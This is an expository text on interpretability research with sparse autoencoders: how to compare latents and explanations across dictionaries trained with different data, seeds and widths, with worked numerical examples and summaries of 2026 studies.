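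Another way to use matched text needs no labels for harmful requests. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) trains SAEs only on safe prompts and uses them to detect unusual ones. Each of the six SAEs is trained on about 206,000 activations, one from the last token of each prompt, or only about 13 for each of its 16,384 latents. Poor coverage of harmful requests could even help, because requests that the SAEs represent badly may stand out. But a harmless request on an unfamiliar subject could stand out for the same reason.

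## Comparing explanations made with different dictionaries

Detection scores for two dictionaries are easy to compare because the labels are the same for both. Explanations in terms of latents are harder to compare because each dictionary has its own latents. If an explanation of a diagnosis uses latent 512 from a medical dictionary and an explanation of a refusal uses latent 512 from a chat dictionary, the shared number is a coincidence. To compare the explanations, someone has to work out which latents in one dictionary, if any, correspond to latents in the other.

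### The cost of separate dictionaries

The most practical loss in using a task-specific dictionary is shared descriptions of latents. When someone works out what a Gemma Scope latent responds to, everyone who uses that dictionary can reuse the description, but descriptions of a task dictionary's latents help only the people who study that task.

Different dictionaries also make circuits harder to compare. A circuit made from SAEs is a graph of latents at several layers and their effects on one another. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) reports that one circuit may contain hundreds of latents, and that researchers often group similar ones by hand to make it readable. Researchers can list the latents that two circuits share if both use the same dictionaries, but if the dictionaries differ, they must match the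 latents first.

Using a separate dictionary for each behaviour also makes it harder to notice that two behaviours depend on the same concept. The study that found some latents shared between several kinds of refusal could detect the overlap because it used the same dictionary for all of them.

Common benchmarks are also much less useful. An SAE trained only on IOI sentences would do badly on most of SAEBench, however well it separated the names. These problems matter little for explaining a single behaviour, but they matter a lot for combining many such explanations into an account of a whole model.

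### One error, two scores

Explained variance looks like a common scale, but it depends on the dataset. Suppose a dictionary leaves an average squared error of 10 on two datasets, and the activations have a variance of 50 on one and 100 on the other. The scores are

$$1 - \frac{10}{50} = 0.80, \qquad 1 - \frac{10}{100} = 0.90$$

The dictionary scores 10 points higher on the second dataset, although its reconstructions are no more accurate. If it scored 80% on both datasets, its error would be 10 on one and 20 on the other.

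Mixing subjects can cause such a difference by itself. If half the tokens come from each of two subjects, with variances $V_1$ and $V_2$ and average activations $m_1$ and $m_2$, the variance of the mixture is

$$V_{mix} = \frac{V_1 + V_2}{2} + \frac{\lVert m_1 - m_2 \rVert_2^2}{4}$$

If two subjects each have a variance of 50 and the squared distance between their averages is 200, an equal mixture of the two has a variance of 100. A dictionary with an error of 10 on each subject then explains 80% of the variance on either one alone and 90% on the two together. A medical SAE that explains 80% of the variance on medical text may therefore be as accurate as a general SAE that explains 90% on web text.

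Running both dictionaries on the same activations solves this problem, because the variance is then the same for both. This doesn't help with dictionaries for different layers or models, whose activations differ in scale.

### Matching latents by direction

The least compute-intensive way to match latents is to compare their decoder directions. For each latent in one dictionary, one finds the latent in the other with the highest cosine similarity and counts the pair as a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. This requires no text, but the threshold is a matter of judgement. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* uses 0.7 for SAEs trained on GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope, because different values separated new latents from redundant ones in the two models.

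Several latents can also choose the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm prevents this by finding the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity. Suppose two latents in each dictionary have these cosine similarities:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Both A1 and A2 are closest to B1. Pairing A1 with B1 would leave A2 with B2, for a total of 1.20. The algorithm instead pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65.

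A one-to-one assignment suits two dictionaries that contain the same concepts in a different order. It works badly when one dictionary has split a concept into several latents, because only one of them can be matched to the corresponding latent in the other dictionary. If the dictionaries have equal widths, it also matches every latent, even one for a disease that the other dictionary lacks, so a threshold is still needed to reject poor matches.

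The two procedures often agree when the dictionaries are trained on the same text. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that both procedures matched almost the same set of latents. The procedures would probably agree less when comparing a general dictionary with a domain dictionary, because those dictionaries differ more in how they divide concepts.

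### Matching latents by activity

Two latents with the same direction may be active on different tokens. One can check this by running both dictionaries on the same text and correlating their activations. For two GPT-2 dictionaries trained on the same web text, the similarity of directions accounted for 87% of the variation in the similarity of activations, among pairs of latents with a cosine similarity above 0.5. For those pairs, comparing directions was therefore a reasonable substitute for comparing activations, and it takes less computation.

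It is hard to choose text for comparing dictionaries from different fields. A latent for a rare drug may never be active on a sample of web text, so there are no activations to correlate. On medical text, latents for fever and infection may be active in so many of the same passages that they look like one concept.

Cao and colleagues compare latents without requiring them to be active on the same tokens. They represent each latent by the contexts where it is most active, weighted by its activation, and calculate how far one set of contexts would have to move to become the other. They designed this method for latents from different layers, whose decoder directions belong to different spaces, and report more accurate matches than with decoder directions. The method may also suit dictionaries trained on different text, though each latent must still be active somewhere in the sample.

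Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tests instead whether removing either latent has the same effect on the model. At the layer where the removal takes place, the squared difference between the two removals, relative to the size of the first, is

$$\epsilon = 1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity of the directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two latents' activations across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of the overall sizes of those activations. If the directions and sizes are identical but $\rho$ is 0.5, the error is 1. Removing nothing would also give an error of 1, since $r$ would be zero.

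Li counts a pair as equivalent if the error is at most 0.25. For given values of $c$ and $\rho$, the lowest possible error is $1 - (c\rho)^2$, so no pair at this layer can count as equivalent unless $c$ is at least 0.87. At the usual threshold of $c = 0.7$, the error would be at least 0.51 even if the latents were active on exactly the same tokens. Many pairs that researchers count as the same latent would therefore not be interchangeable in an experiment.

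Li's main test measures the effect on the model's final output. In three experiments on image models, between 12% and 70% of matched latents passed, and none did when Li shuffled the matches. The formula for the edited layer mispredicted the outcome for at most 1.3% of the pairs in any experiment on the first set of test images, so it is a good screen and needs much less computation. The share that passes might be different in language models.

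### Dictionaries that differ only in random seed

A general dictionary removes the need to match latents only if everyone uses the same trained copy. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that set their initial weights. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder both paired it with the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

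For Pythia-160M, 42% of the latents were shared between runs when the SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on 8 billion tokens. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, 30% were shared. Adding more runs only slowly increased the share of latents with a counterpart. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The unmatched latents were harder to describe on average than shared ones, but some had high readability scores. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in another run seemed to respond to short fragments inside longer words, and the similarity between them was only 0.10. Someone listing the concepts found by the first SAE would have included the country-name latent, but someone using an SAE trained with another seed would probably have missed it.

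The overlap between dictionaries fell as Paulo and Belrose increased the width or the number of active latents, and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs trained with the ordinary sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs. This helps to explain why *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* reports a 94% match between GPT-2 SAEs of equal size, which used that penalty. The paper also counted matches by decoder direction alone, which is an easier criterion to meet.

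Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, to see which latents recur across runs. For each latent, they calculated the share of other runs that contained a match of at least 0.7. The average was about 75%. Just over half of the latents recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% recurred in no more than 5%.

Switching off stable latents damaged the reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than switching off unstable ones, even when the researchers switched off four unstable latents for every stable one to allow for the unstable latents' lower frequency. The unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling, punctuation and fragments of words. These results are reassuring for someone who explains common behaviour with a general dictionary, but less so for rare concepts, because the unstable latents were active on 0.18%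 of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones.

Such concepts appear more often in domain text, so training on it might make their latents more reproducible within the domain. This is a guess, because these experiments all used broad text. One could test it by training several medical and several general dictionaries with different seeds and comparing how often latents for the same list of diseases recur.

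### Different directions in the same space

Two dictionaries can share no latents and still describe the same part of the activation space. Suppose one has the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the other has

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, 1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-2, 1, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(1, -2, 2)$$

No direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so none match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet each set consists of three directions at right angles to each other, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

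Something like this seems to happen in GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents, taken together, occupied similar subspaces in different runs. They reproduced the effect with artificial activations that had 100 true directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 reliably but divided the plane differently with each seed.

Comparing whole groups of latents may show more agreement between two explanations than comparing latents one at a time. But the subspace spanned by a group has no single activation that a person can interpret, so this comparison loses the labels of the individual latents.

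A dictionary can be readable without being reproducible. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, descriptions of the latents could still score well, but hardly any latents recurred between runs. Retraining with another seed is therefore a useful check on a task dictionary whose latents seem to have clear meanings.

### Dictionaries of different widths

Fixing the seed would not determine which latents are right, because latents also depend on the dictionary's width. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* examines whether SAEs find units that are unique, complete and indivisible. It tests completeness by stitching, or inserting latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the error falls, the new latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the combined dictionary probably represents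 the same thing twice, and the new latent should replace its counterparts from the smaller dictionary.

For GPT-2, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary had no close match in a smaller dictionary of 768. Inserting these latents into the smaller dictionary reduced its squared error by almost 10%. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3.

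To test whether latents can be divided further, the researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It split a latent for Einstein into components for science, fame and Germany, among others. A language model given only the components' descriptions picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the directions, so the components leave much of the larger dictionary unexplained.

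An explanation that mentions one latent for Einstein and another that mentions three broader latents could describe the same activation at different levels of detail. The phrase "a Gemma Scope latent" is ambiguous without the model, layer, width and sparsity. Paulo and Belrose report that, according to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, every SAE in the first Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Matches between those dictionaries may therefore be closer than matches between independently trained ones.

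Stitching would also be a good test for domain dictionaries. One could insert each latent of a medical SAE into a general one and measure the change in reconstruction error on held-out medical text. This would show how many of the medical latents capture information that the general SAE misses.

### The same latent on unfamiliar text

Sharing one dictionary also doesn't guarantee that its labels mean the same thing everywhere. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives conditions that a dictionary must meet to be optimal for a given text. In such a dictionary, no latent should be active only when another is, as "labrador" would be if it always occurred with "dog".

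Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in a GPT-2 dictionary trained on OpenWebText. No pair broke the condition on that text or on English Wikipedia, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on code. One latent that represented islands and beaches on web text was active inside nested indentation in code, always together with a broader latent for indentation. Someone who relied on its web label would have wrongly concluded that the model was representing islands and beaches when it processed code.

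This test gives researchers an easy way to check whether a general dictionary suits a new domain before they use its descriptions. An optimal dictionary must meet the condition, but a poor one may meet it too, so passing is only weak evidence of a good fit.

### Five million tokens and 500 million

Small training sets also cause disagreement between dictionaries. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of web text and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. They used four types of SAE and three language models.

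SAEs trained on only 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the full-data SAEs. They also scored similarly at finding known concepts with a single latent, and readability sometimes improved with less data. The reconstruction result is partly due to a lenient test. In one ReLU configuration for Gemma 2 2B, loss recovered rose only from 0.993 to 0.995 between the smallest and largest amounts of data, but these SAEs had around 1,300 or 1,400 active latents per token.

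Individual latents needed much more data. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B. A latent has a consistent partner if it matches the same latent in the 500-million-token SAE by both encoder and decoder. It counts as shared if both cosine similarities are also at least 0.7.

| SAE | Training tokens | Consistent partner | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
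| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

When a latent has a consistent partner in the other dictionary, that is only weak evidence that the two represent the same concept. In one example, a latent for medical topics such as cancer had a consistent partner that responded to mathematical expressions and code. Two of the three example pairs occupy the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely by chance, so the SAEs may have started from the same initial weights. If so, some latents could be partners only because they began as the same random direction, and independently trained SAEs would agree less.

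However, 100% is not a realistic target. The results for Pythia and Llama suggest that two SAEs trained on all 500 million tokens with different seeds might also share only a minority of their latents. If so, the amount of data would not explain all of the gap in the table.

These amounts of data are typical of domain dictionaries. Drori's textbook collections were near the bottom of this range, and the training text for the medical SAEs was near the top. Good reconstruction is therefore no reason to expect another run to find the same latents. The comparison is inexact because Ghosh and colleagues took smaller samples of the whole web, whereas medical text repeats a narrower set of concepts. A medical dictionary of modest width might therefore become reproducible with less text than a general one needs. The million-latent medical SAE had very little text for its width, so it almost certainly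 would not be reproducible.

Training on a small dataset takes less compute, so a sensible precaution is to train several domain dictionaries with different seeds and build explanations mainly from latents that recur across them. A latent that appears in only one dictionary may still be real, but it needs support from an experiment on the model.

### Stable directions and stable activations

Better training methods could reduce the disagreement between runs. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that stable directions are not enough, because an encoder can use the same dictionary in different ways. The toy dictionary from the beginning, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), can rebuild the activation (3, 4.5) exactly in two ways:

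$$3\,d_1 + 4.5\,d_2 = 0.5\,d_2 + 5\,d_3$$

Both use two latents. One explanation would give the first latent an important role, and the other would not mention it at all.

Nelson and colleagues prove that the directions and activations are nearly unique when the reconstruction is accurate, directions that occur together are nearly at right angles, and the data contain varied enough combinations of latents. They made three successive changes to a TopK SAE to bring it closer to these conditions. The first allows negative activations, so that one latent can represent two opposites. The second adds a penalty on overlap between directions, which gives what they call an identifiable SAE. The third replaces the encoder with one that refines its output over five steps.

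The table compares SAEs trained with different seeds. Direction similarity is the average cosine after one-to-one matching. Overlap is the number of latents active in both SAEs on the same input, divided by the number active in either.

| SAE | Artificial data: directions | Artificial data: overlap | Pythia-160M: directions | Pythia-160M: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
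| Negative activations allowed | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Identifiable SAE | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Identifiable SAE, five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The full method was almost perfectly stable on artificial data but slightly less stable than ordinary TopK on Pythia. On Pythia, simply allowing negative activations gave the most stable results, with an overlap of 0.631 between runs. With 40 active latents per token, this means that two runs agree on about 31 of them, compared with about 23 for TopK. However, a latent with two opposite meanings is harder to describe, and this variant scored lower than TopK on removing spurious correlations (0.330 against 0.381).

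Average direction similarity, which *Position* proposes as a standard measure of consistency, would overstate how closely the explanations agree. Even with TopK's score of 0.813, the two dictionaries would often explain the same token with different latents.

The theory applies to two SAEs trained on the same distribution of activations. It gives no guarantee when one SAE is trained on activations from medical text and the other on activations from chat, because the best dictionaries for the two domains may differ. Identifiable SAEs could therefore make each domain's dictionary more reliable without making the two dictionaries comparable.

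### A frozen core

One compromise is for all fields to share a frozen general dictionary and for each to add its own residual dictionary, so that their explanations have the general latents in common. Another seed would have given different general latents, but this matters little because a shared set can be useful without being the only possible one, just as longitude is useful even though the choice of Greenwich as its zero point was arbitrary.

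The latents added by residual dictionaries are no easier to compare than before. If residual dictionaries for chemistry and medicine both represent a drug, someone still has to match the two latents. A circuit that depends mainly on general latents would be easy to compare with others, but one that depends mainly on residual latents would be almost as hard to compare as a circuit from a separate dictionary.

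The core could be more reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. It would be a better shared starting point than a dictionary from a single run, at least for concepts common enough on the web to recur across runs.

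When several dictionaries are fine-tuned from copies of one general dictionary, each latent keeps its position. One can then match latents across the copies by index, without searching for matches, and check how far each latent has moved. However, the more the copies are trained, the less reliable the old descriptions of their latents become.

### Shared text and tests of behaviour

Researchers who use separate dictionaries can compare them on shared text, but the result can depend on which text they use. Each of the Qwen SAEs was more accurate on the kind of text it was trained on, so an average over chat and web text would mostly reflect how much of each was included. Reporting results separately for each kind of text avoids this problem.

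Behavioural tests can compare explanations without matching latents between dictionaries. In the IOI experiments, task, general and supervised dictionaries were all tested on preserving or changing the same prediction, so the results were comparable even though the latents had nothing in common. To compare two explanations of a refusal, one can take each explanation in turn, remove its latents, add back the reconstruction error, and measure the change in the probability of refusing on the same prompts. Li's measure compares the whole change in the output rather than a single probability. Li also applies it to groups of up to eight latents, so an explanation that splits a concept is not at a disadvantage for that reason alone.

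As in the IOI tests, one should also measure how much of the activation each explanation removes.

Two explanations can also predict the same behaviour but attribute it to different causes, as with the Qwen latent that could represent either a harmful request or an upcoming refusal. Only prompts on which their predictions differ can distinguish between them.
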